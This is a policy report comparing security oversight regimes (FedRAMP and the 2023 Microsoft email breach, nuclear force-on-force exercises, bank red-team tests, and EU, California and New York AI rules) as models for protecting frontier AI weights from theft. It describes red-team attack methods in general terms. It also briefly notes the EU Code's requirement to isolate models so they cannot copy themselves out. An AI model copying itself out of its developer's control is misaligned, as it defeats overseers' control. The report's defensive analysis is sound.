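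The acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA considers major disruptions to critical infrastructure inevitable, and the government has shifted its strategy from prevention towards resilience, according to Geller (2026), in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*. Resilience helps a utility, which can restore power after an attack, but not a developer whose weights have been stolen.

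Attackers' restraint may have protected the grid, but it would not protect model weights. A state that breaks into a utility risks retaliation if it causes a blackout, and may gain nothing from doing so until a crisis. Stolen weights can be used at once, and the developer may never notice the theft.

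## FedRAMP and the 2023 theft of US officials' email from Microsoft

Microsoft is more like a frontier developer than most defence contractors or utilities are. It has plenty of money and skilled engineers, and foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to attack it. It sells cloud services (software and computing power that customers use over the internet) to US agencies under a federal security programme called FedRAMP, which RAND has suggested extending to AI. In 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government read senior US officials' email on Microsoft's servers.

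The White House budget office created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to vet the same cloud service. Agencies must use services that FedRAMP has authorised, although nine large agencies have reported using others as well.

### How a cloud service gets authorised

GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the FedRAMP process as it worked at the time of the theft. Each service has an impact level based on the harm a security failure could cause: limited (low), serious (moderate), or severe or catastrophic (high). The level determines which controls the service needs. The provider hires an accredited outside assessor to test them and write a report. Usually, a federal agency that wants the service then reviews the report and decides whether to accept the risk, and the FedRAMP office makes a final check.

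After authorisation, assessors return periodically and the provider must monitor its service continuously. Most people involved came to equate this monitoring with automated scans for software flaws, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*.

The process was expensive and slow. Eight providers estimated for GAO that they had spent between $300,000 and $3.7 million on authorisation. In April 2023, FedRAMP had authorised 300 services and another 92 were going through the process. One provider had waited several months to hear anything about its application. FedRAMP (2025) reported that in late 2024 it had a backlog of nearly 90 services and planned to complete only 50 authorisations in the following year. Final authorisation was taking more than a year, and sometimes almost two.

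### The stolen key

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest public account of the theft. The board was a panel of government officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents. Microsoft cooperated fully with the review.

When someone logs in to a cloud email account, the provider issues a token, a digital pass that gives access to the mailbox. The provider signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who obtains the key can forge tokens. The hackers, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

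Microsoft had planned to retire this key in March 2021. It replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process led to a major outage, and it had no system to warn staff about old keys. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government mailboxes too. This gave the hackers access to almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

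In May and June 2023 the hackers entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Some of the staff whose email they read were preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff noticed unusual access on 15 June, and the next day a detection rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence, which few other victims, if any, had bought. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft a week later. It could not use the log to trace the hackers' earlier activity because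 Microsoft had not collected that data for customers without the licence.

A frontier developer could not count on a customer to report a theft of its weights. The State Department could see that someone was reading its mail, but a developer's customers would see nothing unusual if someone copied the weights.

### What Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft never established how or when the hackers obtained the key, and it lacked the logs that might have provided an answer. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including a corrupt insider and a quantum computer able to break its encryption, but had confirmed none of them nine months after the discovery.

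In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when its software fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and admitted this to the Cyber Safety Review Board that November. It corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked about a correction. Until then, customers were judging their risk on the assumption that Microsoft knew how the theft happened.

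Microsoft suspects that the 2023 theft is linked to a 2021 break-in, when the same group entered its corporate network through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had acquired. The group looked for information about login systems, but Microsoft has no direct evidence that the group took the key then.

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and found that the company had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. It based this judgment partly on a comparison with other large cloud providers, which had safeguards that Microsoft lacked.

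| Weakness at Microsoft | What the board recommended | Example at another provider |
|---|---|---|
| It accepted tokens that it had not issued | Record each token and check it against the record | Google does this as far as possible |
| A key from 2016 still worked in 2023 | Replace keys often and automatically | Google does this where possible |
| One key could sign tokens for every consumer account | Give each customer separate keys | Amazon and Oracle do this |
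| It lacked the logs to investigate the theft of the key | Keep logs for the key's whole active life and at least two more years | None given |
| Customers paid extra for the log that revealed the intrusion | Supply such logs at no extra charge | None given |

The board's recommendation on logs goes much further than the CIP standards, which require utilities to keep them for only 90 days.

Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Joyce (2024), who sat on the board that had criticised Microsoft, credits the company in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant effort to modernise old systems and improve basic security. But in January 2024 Microsoft disclosed another intrusion, in which hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service had entered senior corporate email accounts. The hackers also reached some of Microsoft's source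 code.

### What the authorisation covered

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that the hackers broke into GCC, the cheaper of two versions of Microsoft's government cloud, and that FedRAMP had authorised GCC. Neither ProPublica nor the board gives GCC's impact level.

The board describes no assessment that had identified the weakness. It calls the flaw that let a consumer key open government mailboxes "previously unknown", so a scan for known flaws would not have found it. The key was also old. Microsoft knew it had stopped replacing such keys, so an assessor could have discovered this problem by asking.

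The rules may not have prompted anyone to ask that question. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that federal rules did not consistently require sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. The key also belonged to Microsoft's consumer login system, which an assessor examining the government service may not have looked at. A cloud provider could have met FedRAMP's requirements honestly and still had this weakness, unlike MORSECORP, whose false score concealed that it lacked controls its contract required.

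The theft shows that a rich, technically strong company can hold a federal security authorisation and still fail badly. FedRAMP may be useful even so, because nobody knows how many other intrusions its controls prevented.

Amazon and Google had also gone through FedRAMP, but they had better safeguards for their login systems than Microsoft did. Google redesigned its login system after the group that later stole the officials' email, or one linked to it, broke into the company in 2009. That breach came two years before FedRAMP existed, and it seems to have done more than certification to produce Google's safeguards.

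A regulator could still spread such practices by adding them to its standard, as the board recommended. The board also recommended that government experts carry out special reviews of authorised cloud services in especially high-impact situations, and that CISA check each year which safeguards the major providers use and publish the results, including the names of any that refuse to answer.

### Five years reviewing GCC High

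ProPublica later investigated how FedRAMP handled GCC High, the version of Microsoft's cloud meant for more sensitive government data. Its March 2026 article draws on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, as well as interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020 and sent it to FedRAMP for the final check. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypted data as it moved between servers, which they said Amazon and Google routinely supplied. Microsoft found the request too difficult for the whole product, so the reviewers asked it to start with email alone. They never received the detail they wanted. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process and told Microsoft to start again.

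A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team examined only two of GCC High's many services and found problems with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how quickly it fixed them. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a report warning agencies of unknown risks.

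FedRAMP approved the product mainly because agencies already depended on it. They could use it while the review continued, so by 2024 a refusal would have disrupted several of them. Defence contractors used it too. A regulator of AI developers could face the same problem if agencies adopted a model before anyone had checked how well its developer protected it.

Microsoft disputes much of this account. It says it provided "comprehensive documentation" and never received the team's harshest conclusions. John Bergin, who represented the company in the review, told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so "there was always something missing". He also argued that an accredited assessor had already approved the product, and that FedRAMP should have dealt with the assessor if it distrusted that approval.

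Bergin's complaint about the missing standard is plausible, since The Cyber AB had similar trouble judging how much detail its CMMC assessors wanted, but a missing standard does not explain why other providers satisfied the same reviewers. The reviewers mostly concluded that they could not tell whether GCC High was easy to break into. The evidence does not establish that it was, but a regulator should not certify a product whose security its reviewers cannot judge.

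### Assessors paid by the company they assess

Microsoft chose and paid the firms that assessed GCC High, as FedRAMP's rules allow. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that two of them, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted in 2020 that they could not get enough information from Microsoft to assess it properly. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence, because they might not want to include them in a report their client would read.

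Kratos says it would never approve a product it could not fully examine, and that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. It stands by its official recommendation of GCC High. Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions, and Microsoft says it knows of no private channel. The claim about what the two firms said therefore comes from only one unnamed reviewer. But FedRAMP thought Kratos should have challenged Microsoft more, so it put the firm on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation.

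The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, sees no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. It says assessors should report problems formally so that the provider can fix them. Reporting them privately is a poor substitute, because agencies that read only the official report would not see the warning.

A company that can choose its assessor, as well as pay it, has a reason to pick a lenient one. One provider told GAO that it had trouble finding an assessor that suited its "priorities and budget", and others found that assessors interpreted the same requirements differently. A regulator could remove much of that incentive by collecting the fees and assigning the assessor itself. This would be easier to do for a handful of frontier developers than for hundreds of cloud services.

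### Engineers in China

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for almost ten years to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. US citizens with security clearances supervised the engineers, but these "digital escorts" often lacked the expertise to understand the engineers' work, according to *Zero Trust*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the investigation.

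Microsoft called the arrangement "tightly monitored and supplemented by layers of security mitigations", but stopped using China-based engineers for Pentagon work after the article appeared. It had used the same arrangement for GCC High, although the Justice Department barred foreigners from helping to maintain its systems. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers. The company says it told Justice officials about them before 2020, but an official there told ProPublica that the department learned of the practice from ProPublica's reporting.

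Nobody has publicly linked these engineers to a theft. The case still matters for model weights because RAND lists bribery and infiltration among the ways to steal them. An inspector who relied on a company's security plan could miss the people whose access would be most useful to a thief.

### The redesign since 2025

FedRAMP cleared most of its backlog during the year to September 2025. It authorised 131 services under the existing process, compared with just over 350 in its first 13 years, and cut the final review to less than 30 days. It did this by moving nearly all its staff to the backlog and narrowing the final review. Reviewers now only had to check that agencies had enough information to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate all risk themselves.

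ProPublica reports that the General Services Administration (GSA) now says FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". Agencies must decide that for themselves, but many lack the staff to do so thoroughly. FedRAMP has only about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its lowest in a decade. Former staff call the programme little more than a rubber stamp. The GSA says its reforms have strengthened oversight.

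In March 2025 FedRAMP also announced a new process, 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and less on written descriptions. To stay certified, providers must keep showing that they achieve particular security outcomes. This could partly address the Pentagon's complaint that a CMMC assessment records a network at only one moment. An automated check could flag a seven-year-old signing key if someone had set it to check the age of keys, but it would be less likely to reveal a flaw nobody knew about.

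New FedRAMP rules took effect in July 2026. They replaced the term "authorisation" with "certification", because many people wrongly believed that an authorisation meant the whole government accepted the risk. Classes A to D replace the old impact levels. Providers also have more freedom to set their own security parameters, such as how often they perform a task. FedRAMP will stop accepting new applications under the old process in June 2027, but existing certifications will remain valid until at least the end of 2028.

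FedRAMP has become more open about problems than the grid's regulators are. According to FedRAMP, its public marketplace has shown since July 2026 which services are fixing deficiencies or are under a corrective action plan.

AI companies are among the first to use the new process. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity obtained the first full certification in Class C, roughly the old moderate level. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a pilot certification in the same class, and Anthropic has begun the process for one of its products. No service has yet obtained Class D, the equivalent of the old high level. FedRAMP planned to start testing that class between October 2026 and March 2027.

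These certifications are weak evidence that a developer can protect its weights. FedRAMP covers only systems that can directly affect customers' information. It would cover the servers that run ChatGPT for an agency, but probably not a research server with a copy of the same weights and no customer data.

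## Nuclear plants and banks: regimes that test with a simulated attacker

US nuclear plants and many of Europe's largest banks must undergo simulated attacks as well as document checks. At a nuclear plant, a mock assault team tries to reach the safety equipment. At a bank, hired hackers try to break into systems in live use. These tests come closer than an audit to showing whether a particular kind of attacker would succeed, which is what matters for model weights.

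### The attacker a nuclear plant must defeat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses US nuclear plants, sets how strong an attacker those plants must be able to defeat. It calls this attacker the design basis threat. This resembles the attacker descriptions behind RAND's security levels, but plants are legally required to defend against it. A power plant must stop the attacker from causing a release of radiation. Two fuel factories that handle highly enriched uranium must also prevent its theft.

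Part of the design basis threat is public. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat*, a rule from 2007, made permanent the tougher requirements that the agency had ordered after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The rule describes attackers who are willing to die and may have help from an insider. They can split into several teams, enter from several directions and use a bomb in a car or boat. The rule also added cyberattacks to the threat.

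The number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of their bombs are secret. The NRC keeps such details in separate documents, which it can update without changing the rule as long as the new details fit the public description.

A mandate for AI developers could work the same way. The law could describe the attacker's resources in general terms, and a classified document could list the techniques to defend against. The regulator could then add a new technique without the years of rulemaking that utilities needed for network monitoring. However, the public would have to trust that the classified list was demanding enough.

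Critics have long doubted that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear plants to defend against a strong enough attacker. Several people told the NRC that plants should have to defeat at least 19 attackers, the number who took part in the September 11 attacks. The NRC replied that an official US terrorism report had listed four separate hijackings, not one attack by 19 people. It acknowledged that the FBI had treated them as a single act. A campaign group also wanted shields that could withstand a jumbo jet, but the NRC said airports and airlines were better placed to prevent such an attack.

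In 2006, GAO raised the more basic concern that the NRC appeared to have considered what plants could afford to stop rather than what terrorists could do, because it had removed some weapons from its draft threat after the industry objected. The NRC denied this, but its rule describes the threat as one that private guards "should reasonably have to defend" against, which takes account of companies' capabilities as well as attackers'.

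The design basis threat, which the NRC bases on the tactics of terrorist groups, also leaves out foreign states. Under a rule from the 1960s, plants do not have to defend against an attack by an enemy of the United States, because that is the government's responsibility.

### How the mock attacks work

The NRC has tested plants with mock attacks (force-on-force exercises) since 1991. It originally tested each plant once every eight years but now does so every three, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). In 2005, Congress made it a legal requirement to test each plant at least once every three years.

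The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how an inspection worked in 2025. Inspectors toured the site, studied where the guards would stand and used a model of the plant to play through attacks. They then looked for weaknesses in the plant's defences and wrote attack scenarios to exploit them, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command.

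In the second phase, a trained mock force carried out the scenarios. The attackers tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. Both sides used electronic gear to simulate gunfire. The plant's normal guards stayed on duty to protect it from real attackers, while a second group of guards fought the mock force.

The NRC planned two exercises for each of its 18 inspections in 2025, including one inspection at a fuel factory.

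| Result | What it means | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the plant's defence plan successfully | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed some of the equipment they needed to, but not all of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards failed to show that they could carry out the plan | 2 |
| Indeterminate | A problem with the exercise made the result impossible to judge | 0 |
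| Cancelled | Bad weather (two) or the government shutdown (one) | 3 |

Two of the 33 completed exercises (6%) were ineffective. Between 2018 and 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

After a failure, the plant had to find the cause and correct it, with temporary protection if necessary. The NRC also recorded a formal finding. The NRC grades findings at power plants on a four-level scale, and all eight failures received the lowest grade, "Green", which means very low significance. A Green finding requires no further action from the regulator once the plant has fixed the problem.

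This is a mild response to failing what the NRC calls the most realistic evaluation "short of an actual attack". It makes sense if the exercise is meant to find and fix weaknesses, especially since a plant that expects heavy punishment may put its effort into disputing the result. But it also means the threat of a penalty gives plants little reason to prepare.

### Are the exercises realistic?

The low failure rate could mean that plants are well defended or that the exercises are too easy. One complaint is that plants know about an exercise weeks in advance. The NRC has defended this by saying that a plant needs time to staff two guard forces and to make sure that nobody mistakes the exercise for a real attack. But guards with time to prepare probably perform better than they would on an ordinary night.

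Another complaint was about who played the attackers. In 2004 the industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock force. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, so its employees could be testing their own colleagues. The NRC replied that it controlled the exercises and that nobody attacked the plant where they worked. The 2005 law required the agency to reduce any conflict of interest that could affect the results.

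Simulated combat is also artificial. Exercises stop for time-outs, and some tactics are hard to imitate safely. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), staff accept that this can distort the outcome and give it as a reason to stop treating a failed exercise as a violation. But if artificial conditions make the results unreliable, a pass is also weak evidence that a plant is secure.

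### A larger role for the plants

In 2026 the NRC began to give plants more control over their own tests. President Trump had ordered the agency in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens in its security rules. The commissioners approved most of the staff's proposals in April (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026), and a new inspection procedure followed in June.

| | Until the end of 2025 | 2026 to 2028, under the April decision | After that |
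|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises in each three-year cycle | Two, both run by the NRC | One run by the NRC and one run by the plant, with inspectors watching | One run by the plant, with inspectors watching |
| Who writes the scenario for the NRC's exercise | The NRC | The plant, if it wishes, from targets and attack routes that the NRC chooses | No NRC-run exercise |
| How the NRC treats the result | It labels the exercise effective or ineffective, and a failure is a finding | No such label, and a failure alone is not a finding | Staff must present a transition plan by June 2028 |

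The staff argued that the old labels had created a "win or lose" mentality and led to disputes over scenarios. They wanted plants to focus on finding and fixing their weaknesses. The Nuclear Energy Institute agreed. The NRC already lets plants write the scenarios for their emergency drills, and it will still review and approve any attack scenario a plant writes.

These arguments have some force, but the changes make the test weaker evidence of a plant's security. A plant that writes the scenario knows more about what its defences will face, even if the guards on duty do not. NRC staff warned that the quality of scenarios could vary between plants and that oversight might seem less independent. The NRC will also stop judging whether an exercise was effective, so the only public pass rate will disappear from its annual reports to Congress.

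The staff also planned to use a scoring method developed by the industry to limit how many of the threat's features a single scenario can combine. They said this would keep exercises "challenging yet reasonable" for private guards. They planned to stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate, such as entry through narrow openings in the plant's boundary, and to assess those in other inspections.

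In June the NRC (2026) proposed relaxing the security rules as well. Plants would no longer need at least ten armed responders. They would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would join a full exercise once every three years instead of every year. With the NRC's approval, a plant could rely entirely on police or other outside armed responders. The agency estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save the industry $557 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years.

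The Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger plant security, objected strongly to the proposal. Its nuclear safety director, Edwin Lyman, argued in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that local police lack the training and resources to replace a plant's guards and may be busy elsewhere. When the NRC announced the proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, defended it by saying that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The agency also says plants would still have to detect and stop attackers up to the design basis threat.

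With the regulator running fewer exercises, it will be harder to tell which side is right. The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under Trump's order.

### No mock attack on the plants' computers

A separate rule, 10 CFR 73.54, covers nuclear plants' cybersecurity. A plant must identify the computers that matter to safety, security and emergency response, and protect them against attacks that would corrupt data, block access or disrupt equipment. The rule sets the outcomes a plant must achieve, although the NRC has approved detailed guidance that plants can follow.

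In 2014, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to limit the rule to systems that could directly cause core damage or sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC refused in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*. A narrower rule would have left out systems that an intruder could use to reach the covered ones. FERC found the same problem in the first draft of the grid's monitoring standard.

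NRC inspectors and outside specialists check a sample of each plant's cybersecurity measures. They completed 26 of these inspections in 2025 and recorded 41 findings, two-thirds of all security findings at power plants that year. Cybersecurity has produced more findings than any other area since regular inspections began in 2022. Nearly all the plants' security findings were of very low significance, and the NRC expects the number to fall as cybersecurity programmes mature.

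The NRC has nevertheless decided to inspect cybersecurity every three years instead of every two. Its staff believe plants now comply better, but acknowledged that the change could delay the discovery of weaknesses that plants miss.

The NRC tests a plant's guards with a simulated enemy in force-on-force exercises. Its cybersecurity rule has no equivalent, so the NRC does not send hackers to attack the plant's systems and judges the digital defences mainly by inspection. Model weights need the opposite emphasis, because a thief can copy them without entering the building.

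Incident reports do not fill the gap. No plant has ever used the NRC's dedicated procedure for reporting cyber incidents, but plants have reported such incidents through the general safety and security procedures.

The focus on terrorists also affects how plants protect information about their defences. Plants must keep sensitive security information on computers that are not connected to a network. The NRC has proposed letting staff view it on networked computers protected to NIST SP 800-171, the same 110 requirements that apply to defence contractors. It considers the current restriction too strict, partly because the design basis threat concentrates on non-state attackers. If this change is adopted, a foreign intelligence service seeking a plant's defence plans might have to overcome only the kind of safeguards that RAND lists for SL3.

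### Hiring hackers to attack a bank

Financial regulators have developed the live cyber test that the nuclear programme lacks. The Bank of England introduced its version, CBEST, in 2014 for firms whose failure could disrupt the financial system. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018, which national authorities could choose to adopt.

The EU then made such tests compulsory for selected firms through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. National authorities choose the firms according to their importance and risk, and each must normally undergo a test every three years, although the authority can change the interval. In Britain, regulators ask particular firms to undergo CBEST as part of their supervision.

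The tests follow broadly the same steps under all three schemes:

1. **Preparation.** The bank and its regulator agree which important services to test, such as payments. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the test.
2. **Threat intelligence.** Specialists study which criminal or state-backed groups might attack the bank and how those groups work. They also look for information that a real attacker could find, such as leaked passwords or details about staff. They turn this into attack scenarios.
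3. **The attack.** A red team carries out the scenarios on the bank's live systems, and the bank's security staff have to detect and stop it without knowing that it is a test. Under DORA, this stage lasts at least 12 weeks.
4. **Review and repair.** The attackers and defenders compare notes on what each side did and saw. The bank then writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and its supervisor reviews the plan and follows up on it.

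If the red team cannot get past a defence, the control team can give it help, such as an ordinary employee's login. This is a sensible way to save time, because the testers have only a few months, whereas a real attacker might spend a year looking for a way in. The help lets the testers find out what would happen once an attacker got past the defence, and they record where they needed it.

Secrecy also makes these tests more realistic than the nuclear exercises, in which the guards know that an attack is coming. A bank's security staff cannot prepare, so the test can show whether they would notice an intruder on a normal day.

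The bank pays for the test and usually hires the testers, which creates a conflict of interest similar to the one in FedRAMP and CMMC. Financial authorities reduce this risk by setting standards for testers and following the test from the start. DORA lets some firms use their own staff as attackers, but they must use outsiders for at least every third test. The most important banks must always use outsiders.

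At the end, the authority confirms that the test met the requirements. The schemes have no pass mark, so a bank can lose to the red team at every stage and still comply, as long as it carries out the test properly and deals with the results. This gives the bank little reason to ask for an easy test, but it also means that the confirmation does not certify good security.

### What the hackers find

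The Bank of England publishes anonymous summaries of what CBEST tests reveal. The firms are among the most important in British finance, and most have large security teams and years of experience with regulation. The summaries nevertheless describe many basic weaknesses:

- weak passwords, or passwords stored where an intruder could find them
- staff accounts with more access than their owners need
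- systems with missing updates or insecure settings
- networks with too few internal barriers, so that an intruder can move around easily
- monitoring that does not detect the testers
- employees and help desks that testers can deceive

Auditors found several of the same problems at US defence contractors in 2019. Two-factor login, limited access, monitored logs and prompt updates would address many of them. Large banks have had such controls for years, so the likely problem is that they do not apply them everywhere or keep them working.

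An audit can easily miss weaknesses that a red team could exploit. An auditor may find strong passwords on every account in a sample, but a red team needs only one weak password outside that sample. The team can also combine several faults that would each look minor in an audit report. For example, it might deceive one employee, find a password in a shared folder and use it to enter an unmonitored system.

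Live tests also measure people's reactions. An auditor can confirm that a bank collects activity logs and has an incident response plan, but a red team shows whether anyone reads the logs, recognises the intrusion and acts in time. Such a test might also have shown whether Microsoft would notice forged tokens, but only if the testers had thought of forging them.

The summaries do not name firms, so outsiders cannot see whether a particular bank improved after its test. They also describe what testers found rather than how often criminals or foreign states have succeeded. Fixing these weaknesses probably makes a bank harder to rob, but the summaries do not measure by how much.

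### What the tests cost

Live tests take much more work than most inspections. Under the old system, an NRC force-on-force inspection took about 393 inspector hours, compared with 70 for a cybersecurity inspection. Spread over three years, that was 131 hours a year, or 46% of the time the agency spent on routine security inspections at a plant. The plant also had to pay for a second guard force and the preparation.

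The expense helps explain why the NRC is cutting back. Its staff expected their original proposals to reduce routine security inspection time by 41% to 48%. A bank has to pay for threat intelligence and a red team, and the process can occupy some of its staff for most of a year. Regulators therefore require such tests only from selected firms, and only once every few years.

As with outside assessments, cost would be less of an obstacle for frontier developers. Their tests could also be safer, because the red team could try to steal a worthless file of the same size, stored and guarded like the real weights. But testers who succeeded might also gain access to the real weights, so they would need careful vetting and close supervision.

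### Why the simulated attacker has limits

Nuclear plants and banks both prepare for an attacker weaker than the strongest they could face. Nuclear plants do so partly because the government is supposed to deal with stronger attackers. A private company can hire guards to stop a group of terrorists, but it cannot be expected to defeat a foreign army.

Banks' tests are more ambitious in this respect, because the scenarios can imitate state hackers. Law, ethics and the need to keep the bank running limit what testers can do. Under TIBER-EU, they may not bribe, threaten or blackmail employees, or destroy equipment. They also have far less time and fewer people than a state could use. The attacker in RAND's definition of SL4 has 100 specialists and a year, whereas a bank may face a small team for about three months. A bank that stops such a team has shown that it can resist those people and methods,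 but not that it would resist a full intelligence operation.

A mandate for model weights could not copy the nuclear approach of leaving defense against foreign states to the government, because that defense would be the mandate's main purpose. It could still use the bank approach to test defenses against parts of a state operation. For example, testers could start with the access a bribed engineer would have, without bribing anyone. To imitate other parts, such as attacks that use secret software flaws, a regulator would probably need help from the government's intelligence services.

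## Security duties AI developers already have

Frontier developers already have legal duties to secure their model weights in the European Union and California, and similar duties begin in New York on 1 January 2027. None of these laws names a foreign intelligence service as an attacker that a developer must be able to stop. They rely mainly on plans that developers write themselves, so protection depends largely on how demanding those plans are. A US defence law is more ambitious, but the Pentagon has to turn it into contract terms before it binds any company.

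| Text | Duty to reach a security level | Duty to follow the developer's own plan | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | "Adequate" protection, against attackers that the developer chooses above a minimum | Yes | European Commission, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | None | Yes, and the developer must publish the plan | California's attorney general, since January 2026 |
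| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | None in the act itself | Yes, and the developer must publish the plan | New York's financial regulator, from January 2027 |
| Section 1513 of the US defence act for 2026 | Protection similar to that of national security systems, for the most sensitive AI | None | The Pentagon, through its contracts |

### The EU Code: each developer sets its own goal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not define "adequate". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, but the act still applies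 to it.

A developer that signs the Code must set a "Security Goal" that states which attackers it intends to stop. The goal has to cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". Foreign states are not named, so they count only if the developer expects them to attack. The goal must also account for what the model can do now and may be able to do later. The Commission could therefore argue that the developer of a very capable model ought to expect foreign spies, but the Code does not settle the point. A March 2025 draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final text dropped it.

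The Code's listed safeguards also require a developer to keep a register of every place where it stores the weights, which addresses RAND's warning about a forgotten second copy. According to a summary of the measures against insiders by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, developers must check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could read or change the weights, and train staff to recognise and report insider threats. They must also isolate models so that a model cannot copy itself out, and check the training data for signs of tampering. A developer may replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective, much as the payment card rules allow.

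A model is exempt if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little from stealing the exempt model.

The Code requires regular security reviews by independent external experts but does not task the Commission with assigning them. If developers choose and pay their reviewers, they will have the same incentive as cloud providers under FedRAMP to prefer lenient ones.

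The other outsider is the Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to demand documents, evaluate models directly or through experts it appoints, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission's power to evaluate models is poorly suited to checking security. The act describes access to a model through its interface or by technical means such as source code, which works better for testing what the model can do than for inspecting the servers that hold it. The Commission can still fine a developer that ignores its own Security Goal, but it may have to judge the security from documents, as auditors of the US grid do.

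The public will see even less, because signatories must keep detailed records for ten years but need to publish only high-level summaries of their frameworks, and only where that would help to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A developer with an undemanding security goal may therefore face little embarrassment. The Code is stricter about disclosure to the regulator. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of its weights.

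### California and New York: publish a plan and follow it

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, the developer's practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" most naturally includes the weights of a model that customers can use online but cannot download.

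The law sets no minimum for those practices. A developer could describe defences that would stop only ordinary criminals, build them, and comply. A rival that promised SL4 and achieved SL3 would break the law despite having better security. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, so a developer has a legal reason to promise little and describe it vaguely.

A developer can also lower its own standard by publishing an updated policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, makes this criticism in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It wants federal agencies to have the power to set formal standards and enforce them.

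Much of the security material may never become public because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers can remove details from the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. This is reasonable, since a full description of the defences would help a thief. Developers must keep the complete version for five years, so the attorney general could later compare it with what they had built.

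*California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that the Legislature's intent is "to create more transparency", so it is unfair to fault the law for lacking a security level that legislators did not try to set. Binding a developer to its own framework also has some value, because an employee who knows that the developer has ignored it can point to a specific breach of the law, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers. The MORSECORP case began with an insider in a similar position.

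The reporting rule has a larger gap. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly for espionage, the rule would not require the developer to report the theft.

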